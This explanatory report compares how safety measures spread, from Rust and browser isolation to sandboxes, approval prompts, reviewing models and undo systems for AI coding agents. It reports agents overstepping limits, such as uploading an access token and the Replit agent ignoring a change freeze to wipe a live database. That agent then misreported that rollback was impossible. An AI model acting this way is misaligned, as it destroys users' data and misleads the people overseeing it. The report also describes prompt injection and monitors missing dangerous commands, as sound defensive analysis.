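The lowest layers of an operating system are mostly written in the programming languages C and C++. A program in either language can write past the end of the memory set aside for it, or keep using memory it has already released. Attackers exploit these mistakes to take control of a device. Rust, a newer language, gives programmers similar control over the hardware, but its compiler, the tool that turns code into a runnable program, rejects most code that could make these mistakes. About 4 per cent of the Rust code in Android, Google's operating system for phones, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers may do some things the compiler cannot check.

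In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) compared what happened to Rust and C++ changes after programmers at Google submitted them. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Among medium and large changes, engineers rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes.

Rust probably saves the most time by reducing rollbacks. When engineers withdraw a faulty change, they have to redo the work and review it again, and they may have to rebuild the system and investigate the fault while other teams wait. Vander Stoep adds that these investigations often lead to new safeguards, which slow development further. Google had previously relied on sandboxes, extra checks while programs run, and urgent repairs, all of which he says reduced performance and took up programmers' time. So Rust can save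 time partly by reducing the need for other safeguards.

To compare like with like, he grouped changes by size and counted only those by Android's own platform developers, many of whom work in both languages. Rust code does slightly more per line than C++, so a Rust change of a given size probably does a little more, and the comparison if anything favours C++. The gap in revisions has persisted since 2023.

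The matching still cannot show how much of the difference Rust caused. Two changes of 200 lines can differ greatly in difficulty. Adding a new Rust component may be easier than altering C++ code that other parts of the system have depended on for fifteen years. Google did not assign the languages at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it, or the most enthusiastic programmers may have moved to it first. Vander Stoep suspects that the team's growing expertise explains much of the improvement in Rust's review times between 2023 and 2024. A stronger test would give the same programmers comparable tasks and assign the language at random.

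The figures also start when a programmer submits a change, so they leave out time spent learning Rust and fixing compiler errors before submission. If the compiler catches a mistake that a reviewer would otherwise have found, some of the time saved in review may have been spent by the programmer earlier. The gap in rollbacks is harder to explain this way, since a rollback means that both the programmer and the reviewer missed a fault.

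Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. Vander Stoep compares this with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++, and concludes that Rust's rate is more than a thousand times lower. But people have had much longer to find faults in the older code, and one case is not much to estimate a rate from. Even if Rust's true rate were 50 times higher, it would still have about a hundredth as many vulnerabilities per line.

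By 2025, Google's developers were adding slightly more lines of Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting the lines they removed. This shows that a large engineering organisation came to prefer Rust, the safer language, for much of its new code. It is weak evidence about market share, since very few phone buyers know which language their phone's software uses.

### Isolation in the web browser

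A web browser runs programs written by strangers every time its user opens a page. Early browsers ran everything in one process, so one faulty page could crash the whole browser, and an attacker who exploited a fault could often reach the user's files. When Google released Chrome in 2008, it put the part that interprets web pages into separate processes with restricted access to the computer. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and colleagues, 2008) describes a design that contained attacks while still working with existing websites. Users could notice one benefit immediately, because a crash usually closed only one tab or a few.

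Pages from different websites could still share a process. In January 2018, researchers published an attack called Spectre that could let a program read data elsewhere in its own process, such as another site's password. Google responded by giving each site its own process. Reis (2018) reported in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* that this safeguard used about 10 to 13 per cent more memory and that Google had turned it on for 99 per cent of desktop users. Phones have less memory to spare, so when Google brought the safeguard to Android in 2019, it covered only sites where users log in, and only on phones with enough memory. That version used about 3 to 5 per cent more memory.

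Isolation did not prevent Chrome's success, but we cannot tell from this history whether people chose Chrome because of it. StatCounter estimates that Chrome overtook Microsoft's Internet Explorer in May 2012 and became the most widely used browser in the world. Chrome was also fast, free and heavily promoted by Google. Internet Explorer had itself limited what web pages could do to the computer since 2007 on newer versions of Windows, and it still lost users. Chrome's protection against Spectre came long after it had taken the lead.

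Compatibility can delay a safeguard, as it did in Firefox. Its users relied on thousands of add-ons, many of them written for a browser that ran as a single process, whereas Chrome had started with no old add-ons to support. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, did not begin running web pages in a separate process for ordinary users until 2016. In 2017 it dropped support for the old type of add-on, which angered some of the browser's most loyal users. It did not give each website its own process until 2021.

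### What separated quick adoption from slow

All these safeguards eventually spread, so we cannot use them to estimate how often good safeguards never do. The most useful comparison is between passenger and freight trains, because the invention, the supplier and many of the buyers were the same.

Companies tended to adopt safety improvements sooner when they could benefit without waiting for others. A railway that fitted the brakes to its own passenger trains could use them straight away, but a freight company depended on the owners of every other car in the train. Google can write one new part of Android in Rust and leave the surrounding C++ in place. Chrome could isolate websites without their owners changing anything, but Mozilla had to either wait for developers to update their add-ons or break them.

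It also mattered whether the people harmed by a missing safeguard could influence the choice. Passengers and newspapers put pressure on railways after fatal collisions, but a dead brakeman cost his employer little. Google's programmers felt the lack of transactions in their daily work and could complain to colleagues who were able to build a better database. Shoppers whose gift cards were spent by someone else can't influence the programmer who wrote the shop's software in this way, and may never learn what went wrong.

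Buyers could see the price or speed of the less safe product at once, but its weakness often caused problems only later. British railway directors compared the purchase prices of two brakes years before the Armagh rail disaster. A programmer who chose MongoDB in 2010 got a working application within days, and might not need to change two documents together until the application had grown. By then, moving the data and code to a database that already had transactions was expensive, so many customers had reason to wait for MongoDB to add them.

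## Does isolation let AI agents work with less supervision?

Like a web page, a coding agent runs programs on the user's computer that the user hasn't read. Chrome can confine web pages tightly because few of them need the user's files. A coding agent does need them, since it has to change source code, run tests and download the components a program depends on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes agents made, taken from an internal incident log. Agents deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

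Companies therefore made their agents ask before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally requested approval for every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default purposefully conservative. Approval prompts are simple to build, work with any tool on any computer, and leave the decision to the person who knows which files matter. But nobody can start a large job and walk away, because the agent soon stops and waits for an answer.

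### Why people stop reading the prompts

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them without looking. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

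The same article reports a more telling experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic published the results to promote a replacement for prompts. Even so, the low refusal rate early on suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

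Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 incident reports, found 31 in which the prompt didn't tell the user enough. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that products usually show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the formats it compares. People seem to engage more when the question is meaningful. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, although this may be because they prefer another approach, not because the plans are dangerous.

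Many users bypass approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Nearly all of these rules were very broad, such as allowing any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. Many developers thus move from step-by-step approval to none, and isolation is meant to offer them something in between.

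### A sandboxed command, step by step

A developer might ask Claude Code to fix a failing test in an online shop's code after typing "/sandbox" and choosing the mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the product's documentation as of May 2026, explains what happens next.

When the agent decides to run the shop's tests, Claude Code starts the command under restrictions that the operating system enforces, using a tool called Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux. The same restrictions apply to any programs the command starts, so the agent can't escape them by putting a command inside a script.

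The tests are allowed to read nearly every file on the computer, except in directories that the settings exclude. This is more access than most people would expect a sandbox to give. A developer who keeps passwords or private documents in other folders has to exclude those too.

Write access is much more limited. The tests can create, change or delete files only in the folder where the developer started Claude Code and its subfolders. The operating system blocks any attempt to save a file elsewhere. But the shop's source code is in the permitted area, so a mistaken command can still ruin it.

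Next, the tests need a component from the internet. The command has to connect through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests only to approved domains. If the domain is new, Claude Code prompts the developer, who can refuse it, allow it once or allow it permanently. A company can also set Claude Code to block unapproved domains without prompting.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the feature, explains why both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could send out any file it can read. Without the file limit, it could alter the system to give itself network access.

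If a command fails because of these limits, the agent may ask to run it outside the sandbox, and the developer then sees an ordinary approval prompt. Claude Code also still asks before running a command to delete the user's home directory or another critical folder.

The sandbox covers only commands. When the agent edits a file with its built-in tool, Claude Code applies its usual permission rules, so it may ask about a change that a sandboxed command could have made without asking. Separate programs that connect the agent to other services also run outside the sandbox. For this reason, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises against relying on the command sandbox alone for unattended work. It recommends running the whole agent in a container (a packaged, partly separate environment) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

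### How Codex and Cursor differ

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a similar way, but its users don't have to switch isolation on, as Claude Code users do. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex applies isolation automatically in its default mode, where it can read files, make edits and run routine commands within the project but asks before going further. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that network access is off by default.

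Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also runs sandboxed commands automatically. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* presents this as an alternative to long lists of permitted commands, though users can choose "Ask Every Time" instead. Sandboxed commands at first had no network access, but a later version lets users allow their own list of domains, that list plus Cursor's defaults, or unrestricted access. Zed, another code editor, now sandboxes its agent's commands by default, blocking network access and writes outside the project.

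All these products keep the approval prompt but show it only when the agent tries to reach outside its isolated environment. The developer then decides only whether to allow access to a new website or folder, instead of judging whether each command is safe. This is easier, but the developer still has to know which websites are trustworthy.

### What the 84 per cent figure measures

When Anthropic introduced its sandbox in October 2025, it reported that isolation reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. This is the best-known figure in favour of isolation, but Anthropic didn't say how many employees or sessions the figure covers, or how it chose the sessions it compared. Its employees also know the product unusually well and can probably configure the sandbox better than most customers.

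The 84 per cent figure measures only the reduction in prompts, not how much work people finished, how much time they saved or how much harm they avoided. In the invented job described earlier, isolation also cut approvals by 84 per cent, from 25 to four, but this saved over ten minutes only because each approval took half a minute. If the developer were at the screen and approved each prompt within two seconds, removing 21 prompts would save 42 seconds. Removing just one prompt could save an hour if it would have appeared just after the developer went to lunch.

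Even with 84 per cent fewer permission prompts, a developer may still have to stay nearby. If prompts arrive independently and at random, a job that used to average five prompts now averages 0.8, and its chance of finishing without any rises from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. A longer job whose average falls from 25 prompts to four still has only about a 2 per cent chance. Real prompts probably cluster, since one permanent approval of a website covers all later visits, which would make uninterrupted runs more common. For a developer who wants to walk away, a few settings made in advance could therefore matter more than the overall percentage reduction.

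Fewer prompts might make people read the remaining ones more carefully. With a sandbox, a developer who would have seen 60 prompts sees about ten, and testers in Anthropic's experiment caught a larger share of dangerous commands early in a session than after 50 prompts. But that experiment didn't include a sandbox, and even its best detection rate, 17 per cent, is too low to rely on people catching dangerous commands in the remaining prompts.

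Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones, a smaller reduction than Anthropic's. The difference doesn't show that Cursor's sandbox is less effective, because sandboxing can remove more prompts from an agent that asks about nearly every command than from one whose users have already approved common commands. The paper also says that isolation saves users hours of manual review, but it gives no measurement of that time and doesn't say whether the sandboxed and unsandboxed agents were doing similar work.

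No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured completion time, interruptions or autonomy for the same jobs with and without isolation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) records prompts, the time people spend intervening and whether the agent completes the required actions. Those measures would suit such a study, but the paper compares three ways of setting permissions, none of which is a sandbox. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code was working for longer without human involvement, but models were improving over the same period, so the trend can't show what isolation contributed.

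Isolation could also replace only some of the supervision. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt agents, 65 per cent said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A sandbox can contain such a command, but it cannot check whether the agent is repairing the right test. Developers may therefore still have to watch the work even if they stop approving commands. In the survey, 57 per cent said they watched it.

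### What isolation costs the user

The time that isolation adds depends on the method. Anthropic says its command sandbox adds minimal overhead, though some file operations are slightly slower. Virtual machines separate the agent more completely but start more slowly. Haugland's team chose Seatbelt over virtual machines for Macs because it considered their start-up delay and memory use unacceptable.

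Research prototypes that also save a copy of the files before a command give a rough upper range for the delay. The prototype in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) adds about half a second to each command it allows and 1.5 seconds to each one it blocks, so a job with 100 allowed commands takes about 50 seconds longer. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, mainly because the prototype first copied a 250-megabyte project. That is 39 per cent longer, although the paper reports 14.5 per cent. In a half-hour job, these delays matter less than a few slow approvals.

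Tools that stop working are a bigger nuisance. According to Claude Code's documentation, Docker, which many developers use to run programs in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox, and neither does a common tool for watching files for changes. Developers can exempt such programs, but they then run without the sandbox's protection. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported that sandboxed commands couldn't look up internet addresses, that a search tool hung, and that the sandbox wouldn't start on a new version of macOS. Complaints on a support forum don't show how common these failures are.

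Haugland describes how Cursor's agent would also waste time repeating a command that the sandbox had blocked, without asking for wider permission. Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible, and says the agent then performed significantly better on internal tests. An agent therefore needs to understand its sandbox. Otherwise, the developer avoids approval prompts but the job stalls.

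Claude Code's sandbox is easy to set up on a Mac, where it needs no extra software. On Linux, the developer has to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a change to the system's security settings. Anthropic rates the effort of setting up a container as medium or higher, and a virtual machine as high. A session on Anthropic's servers needs no set-up, but it requires a subscription and moves the work off the customer's machine.

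Sandboxing still takes work after installation, because new tools and websites may need new permissions. Anthropic describes it as "safe but high-maintenance". Each permission also gives the agent more access, and a developer who is tired of failures may allow too much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox keeps the agent within bounds only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

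A company's security staff may also see less of what an isolated agent does. They often install monitoring software on employees' laptops to record which programs run and which addresses those programs contact. This software may record a virtual machine as a single program and miss what happens inside it. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) tested five sandboxes that run agents in small virtual machines on Macs, and only Docker Sandboxes displayed the domains that the agent had contacted. Prasakis built one of the other four.

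Isolation can give security staff more information if the product sends all traffic through one point. Claude Code lets a company replace the standard proxy with its own, which can log every request and inspect encrypted traffic. Cursor lets administrators set the permitted domains for everyone. But somebody has to build and maintain such a system. Without it, companies may have few records of what their agents do, since only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agents' actions.

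### How many people use a sandbox

Isolation is on by default in Codex and Zed but optional in Claude Code. Even with isolation switched on, the version of Claude Code that Anthropic documented in May 2026 displayed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox if the sandbox couldn't start. Companies can change a setting so that Claude Code stops working instead, much as Westinghouse's automatic brake stopped the train when something broke.

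None of these companies seems to have published how many users turn isolation off. Haugland reported in February 2026 that a third of Cursor's requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox. Anthropic says 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The company recommends using that mode inside a container or a virtual machine, so some of those sessions may be isolated.

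The only figures on people who gave up sandboxes come from a small, informal survey by Prasakis. Of the 68 coding agent users who responded, 26 used a sandbox, seven had stopped using one and 35 had never used one. Among the 33 who had used one, eight complained about network connections, eight about having to recreate their tools and settings, and seven about sharing files with the rest of the computer. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

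Prasakis found the respondents through a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and a university course, and a third of them worked in security, so they were probably more likely than most people to use a sandbox. But 26 of the 68 used Codex, which isolates commands automatically, so some may have worked in a sandbox without knowing it. Of those who said they had never used one, 60 per cent had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. If sandboxes were on by default, the people who had never considered one would use it without having to be persuaded.

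In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", rather than isolation, the default for most individual and team plans, replacing step-by-step approval. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews each risky action and blocks those that look destructive or that the user hasn't authorised. This requires almost no set-up. It can also distinguish between actions that a sandbox would treat alike, such as sending code to the team's private repository and sending it to a public one.

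The reviewing model makes mistakes that a correctly configured sandbox wouldn't, because a sandbox can prevent a command from deleting files outside the project without recognising it as dangerous. In the experiment with paid testers, the model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but missed the other 11 per cent. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points to that 11 per cent. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewing model missed 17 per cent.

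Anthropic reports that customers on its team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode, a different safeguard from isolation, submit about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for review). Pull requests measure finished work more closely than prompt counts do, but the larger number may include more that reviewers reject. Customers also chose whether to adopt auto mode, so the increase may have other causes.

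The two safeguards can work together. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's internal setup for Codex. Codex must run in a sandbox, a managed list determines which websites it may reach, and a reviewing agent handles eligible requests to go beyond these limits. Routine commands then need no review, and employees have fewer exceptions to consider.

### Limiting what hostile text can make an agent do

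A sandbox limits where an agent can act, but some jobs require it to act outside it. An assistant that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers and send replies. In an attack called prompt injection, one of those messages may contain instructions to forward private documents, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its user. Blocking network access isn't a solution, because the assistant needs it to send email.

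*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a design that separates the user's instructions from the text the agent reads. Suppose a user asks the agent to send an agenda to everyone named in some meeting notes. One model sees the request but not the notes, and writes a short program that finds the addresses and sends the agenda. A second model reads the notes and extracts the addresses, but has no tools, so it can't send anything. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action.

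A hostile sentence in the notes could still make the second model extract a wrong address, but it couldn't add a new step to the program, such as searching the user's files for passwords. The rules can also stop the agenda from going to an unauthorized address.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77 per cent with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84 per cent. The design has particular trouble when the next step depends on the contents of a document. If a user writes "do what this email asks", the planning model can't plan the work without seeing the email.

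Separating the parts of an agent also slows it down. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews an earlier system called IsolateGPT, which keeps an assistant's third-party apps apart and lets them exchange information only through controlled channels. Its overhead was under 30 per cent on most of the queries tested.

Whether a customer would accept such losses depends on what it already lets agents do. Someone who lets an agent handle email freely would see CaMeL fail at more tasks and get no visible benefit until an attack occurred. A company that forbids agents to read outside email at all would gain most of those tasks. The CaMeL paper also acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the security rules, and that users may have to approve actions the rules don't allow. Rules that are too strict would bring back frequent approval prompts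 and the fatigue they cause.

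## Do transactions and undo help AI agents finish sooner?

A sandbox can't contain the mistakes of an agent that books a holiday, because every booking takes effect on another company's computers. Suppose the agent reserves a hotel and a rental car, emails the itinerary to the traveller's family, and then can't find a flight. The traveller has to cancel both bookings and email the family a correction. No single database holds the records of the hotel, the airline and the car-hire firm, so a database can't treat all the steps as one transaction.

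*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar trip to describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and provides some of the same protection. The agent makes its reservations immediately, and Atomix records how to cancel each one. When the agent tries to send the confirmation email, Atomix holds the message and tells the agent it is queued. If every booking succeeds, Atomix sends the email. If the flight fails, it discards the email and cancels the other bookings, although the hotel may charge a fee.

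Atomix needs to know in advance what kind of effect each tool has. It sorts effects into three main classes.

| Class of effect | Examples | When it happens | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database change, hotel reservation | At once | Atomix undoes it, sometimes at a cost |
| Bufferable | Write to a local file | Once the whole task has succeeded | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email, bank transfer, physical action | Once the whole task has succeeded | Atomix never carries it out |

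An optional fourth class covers services, such as some payment systems, that recognise a repeated request and don't charge the customer twice.

Under this arrangement, others can see unfinished work that a database transaction would hide. The hotel sees the reservation immediately, so another guest may lose the last room to a booking that Atomix cancels a minute later.

An AI agent with transactions and undo could save a traveller time by cancelling bookings itself when something goes wrong, and by letting the traveller approve the whole trip once instead of approving each booking. Few papers have measured how much time either saves.

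### Cordon's saving, with and without the wait

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Its system makes an agent's file changes in a private copy and holds the agent's outgoing messages in an outbox. It records which earlier results each action depends on, and checks the whole task before making anything final. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read a log containing a secret key, summarise the log and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but together they could send the key to people who shouldn't have it.

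Chen and colleagues ran 45 tasks in which an agent without Cordon always broke a rule, such as by sending out a secret or deleting many files. Cordon caught all 45 violations before they took effect, while a set of defences modelled on existing products caught 14. The table shows how long the tasks took, including the wait for approval.

| Way of working | Mean time per task | Model calls, all tasks | Approval requests |
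|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Cordon, risky actions rejected | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |
| Cordon, some rejected and some approved | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |
| Cordon, risky actions approved | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |

The paper's introduction reports a time saving of 24.6 to 27.9 per cent, but that figure excludes the time spent waiting for approval. With the wait included, tasks were 7.5 per cent faster when the risky actions were rejected and 22.7 per cent slower when they were approved.

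The wait in this test was also short. The advertised saving implies that a task took about 19 seconds without it, so each approval in the last row took 12 or 13 seconds. The median wait for all human input in the TraceLab study was 1.4 minutes. With a wait that long, an approved task would take over 100 seconds, about four times as long as without Cordon.

Chen and colleagues attribute the saving to unsafe runs ending early. Cordon stopped the agent before most of the work it would otherwise have gone on to do, which was writing commands, running them and reasoning about the results. The gains were largest when the agent was about to send out a secret. Mass-deletion tasks were mostly slower with Cordon, because the agent went on to do recovery work after Cordon had cancelled the deletions. Early stopping may not be the whole explanation, since the approved runs needed the fewest model calls.

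A run that stops early may leave work unfinished. If colleagues still need to hear about the outage, someone has to rewrite the message without the key, and the 23.64 seconds don't include that time.

On harmless work, Cordon would have nothing to stop. Its record-keeping and checks took 22 to 23 per cent of the running time, or roughly four seconds per task, and would probably delay a harmless task by about as much without saving any time. Chen and colleagues tried two ordinary benchmarks, but reported only whether the agent got the tasks right. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the score was 87.5 per cent without Cordon and 90.0 per cent with it, a difference they regard as noise. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it was 100 per cent both times. These results suggest that Cordon doesn't make an agent worse at ordinary work, but they don't show whether it makes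 the work faster or slower.

The timings also leave out the repair work that Cordon prevents, which is the best argument for it. Nobody in the test had to replace a leaked key or rebuild deleted files. If Cordon adds four seconds to every task and such a repair takes an hour, it breaks even by preventing one failure in every 900 tasks, provided it rarely raises a false alarm. An agent that often handles secrets might well fail more often than that, but the paper doesn't estimate how often failures happen in normal use.

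A separate test measured undo itself in 15 trials where an agent's step went wrong and the system had to restore the workspace so the job could continue. Cordon's rollback took about 4 milliseconds and let the job continue in every trial. The usual undo commands in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, took 11 or 12 milliseconds but typically left 73 differences behind, and the job could not continue in any trial. With a clean-up command added, it could continue in 12 of the 15. The benefit a user would notice is not having to find and remove 73 leftovers by hand, since a 7-millisecond difference is too small to notice.

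### Recovering from failed tool calls

Agents also lose time when a tool fails halfway through a job. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by making tool calls fail at random while an agent handled requests from a shop's customers. Some calls failed before the tool acted. Others failed after it acted but before the agent received an answer, so an agent that simply retried could make the same change twice.

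When 30 per cent of calls failed, agents using Atomix finished 57 per cent of tasks without leaving duplicates or half-made changes. Six alternatives achieved between 0 and 7 per cent, but checkpoint replay, which returns the agent to a saved state and runs the steps again, reached 53 per cent. With 30 tasks each, Atomix had 17 successes and checkpoint replay had 16, a difference that is not statistically significant. A larger comparison, with 114 attempts each and 10 per cent of calls failing, also showed no clear difference.

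Mohammadi and colleagues found a bigger gap when the agent had to send emails. Replay restores the agent's state but can't unsend an email, and may send it again. In 500 trials where the email should not have gone out, replay sent it 200 times and Atomix never did. Both sent all 500 emails that should have gone out.

The fault test doesn't show how much Atomix would help in ordinary use. The paper calls its failure rate "a stress knob", not an estimate of how often tools really fail. If a task needs ten calls and 30 per cent of calls fail, about 97 per cent of tasks will have at least one failure. If only one call in a thousand fails, about 1 per cent of tasks will have a failure, and better recovery can't help the rest.

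Atomix's advantage also depends on whether failures come in clusters, as real ones often do, for example when a website is down for a minute. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 10 per cent of calls fail independently, Atomix completed 73 per cent of tasks cleanly and an agent with no transactions completed 27 per cent. When they made about 12 per cent of calls fail in bursts of three, the figures were 67 and 60. Most of the gap disappeared because there were fewer separate episodes of failure in each task.

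With no injected faults, tasks took 163.9 seconds with Atomix and 171.2 seconds without it. The difference is probably due to chance, because Atomix removes no work from a task that goes well. The similar times do suggest that the protection adds little time, as does the paper's measurement of less than 0.01 milliseconds added per step. For the runs with faults, the paper reports how many tasks succeeded but not how long they took.

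Undo can also improve the quality of an agent's work. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data analysis agent that explores the data, runs code and checks the result before keeping it. If the check fails, the agent tries again, and the system removes the failed attempt from the agent's files and memory. On 104 tasks, this agent scored 74.6 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for Claude Code using the same model. In one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 per cent when failed attempts stayed in the files and memory, which suggests that an agent's own mistakes mislead it later.

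Sun and colleagues' agent scored higher than Claude Code but needed 22.8 steps of code per task, against 9.4, and cost 10 cents per task, against 8. With a stronger model, its lead shrank to about three points and its cost rose to five times Claude Code's. The paper doesn't report how long the tasks took. A customer could still finish sooner if the extra steps took less time than correcting Claude Code's additional wrong answers, but nobody can calculate that from the published results.

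### Trying several things at once

Undo could bring larger gains by changing how an agent works. An agent that can discard a failed attempt cheaply can try several solutions at the same time and keep the first that succeeds. If each attempt takes T minutes and has a chance p of success, and n attempts run together in repeated rounds, the average time to a success is

T / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Suppose an attempt to fix a bug takes ten minutes and works half the time. Trying one fix after another takes 20 minutes on average. Trying three at once takes about 11.4 minutes but uses more computing, with an average of 3.4 attempts instead of two. If each attempt works 90 per cent of the time, the average only falls from 11.1 minutes to 10, so parallel attempts help mainly with hard problems. These averages hold only if attempts fail independently. Copies of the same model often make the same mistake,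 which reduces the gain.

If an agent makes three attempts at once in the same folder, they can overwrite each other's files. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that gives each attempt what looks like its own copy of the whole folder but stores only the files that the attempt changes. The first attempt to pass the tests replaces the original, and the system discards the rest. Making a copy took about a third of a millisecond, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Agents can already get a similar effect with temporary folders or duplicate containers, but these are slower and may miss some changes. Wang and Zheng didn't time an agent on a whole task, so they don't show how much the faster copies matter to a user.

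This approach also depends on good tests. If a wrong fix passes them after eight minutes and a correct one would pass after nine, the wrong fix is accepted because it passes first. Without reliable tests, a person has to compare three results instead of reviewing one, which could easily take more time than the parallel attempts saved.

Better evidence of a speed gain comes from starting actions early. Usually, an agent's model chooses an action, then waits for the tool to finish before choosing the next. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) let a smaller, faster model guess the next action and start it in advance. If the guess is right, the result is ready sooner. Otherwise, the system ignores the result. The guesses were right up to 55 per cent of the time, and the total delay fell by up to 20 per cent.

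Starting a guessed action early is dangerous if the action changes something. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) therefore limits early starts to actions such as searches and database reads, and excludes irreversible changes. *AOSpec* (2026) instead starts some actions in isolated copies, where a wrong guess does no harm. On Terminal-Bench, it cut total time by 11.8 to 32.5 per cent across several agents and models. The gain was larger with faster models, because waiting for tools made up more of the total time.

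Of the systems described here, AOSpec comes closest to the brake argument, because isolation lets the agent act before the model has finished deciding. The paper's figures come from replaying recorded sessions, so they show how much sooner the same steps could have finished. They don't show how much sooner people got their work done, and they leave out any time a person spends checking the result.

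### Branches of a database

Copying files is not enough when each attempt also changes a database. Several companies sell databases that can create branches, which are separate versions that share their unchanged data. An agent can alter a branch, test the result, and then keep or delete the branch. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, one of these companies, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. Agents evidently use undo heavily when they have it, but this doesn't show whether they finish sooner.

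*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested Neon, three competing products and two methods built into the PostgreSQL database. The tests covered five kinds of work an agent might do, including developing software and simulating a supply chain. None of the systems completed all five within two hours.

Neon gives each branch its own computer, which keeps reads fast but makes creating a branch about 25 times slower than in its rival, Dolt. Neon's cloud service also allowed only 20 active branches at once, and Neon finished 25 of the 100 steps in the software test. Dolt creates branches almost instantly and completed that test, but as branches and changes accumulated, its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) also reports that no product it tested completed its benchmark, and that many took seconds or minutes to provide a branch.

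Waiting a few seconds for each branch matters little to a developer whose agent tries three changes to a customer database in half an hour, but it is too slow for a search through thousands of possible delivery plans. Ang and colleagues designed their tests around the demanding jobs they expect agents to do in future, so the failures don't rule out using today's products for smaller ones. But no published comparison seems to show how much time customers save by using branches for the same job.

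### The deletion at Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs applications for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an application. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

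When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data. He tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding the records by hand. A rollback saves time only if users know that it exists and covers what they have lost, and an agent that has just caused the damage is a poor source of advice on this.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating the database an agent uses during development from the one customers use. Masad also said the company was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code, and he pointed to the existing button for restoring a whole project.

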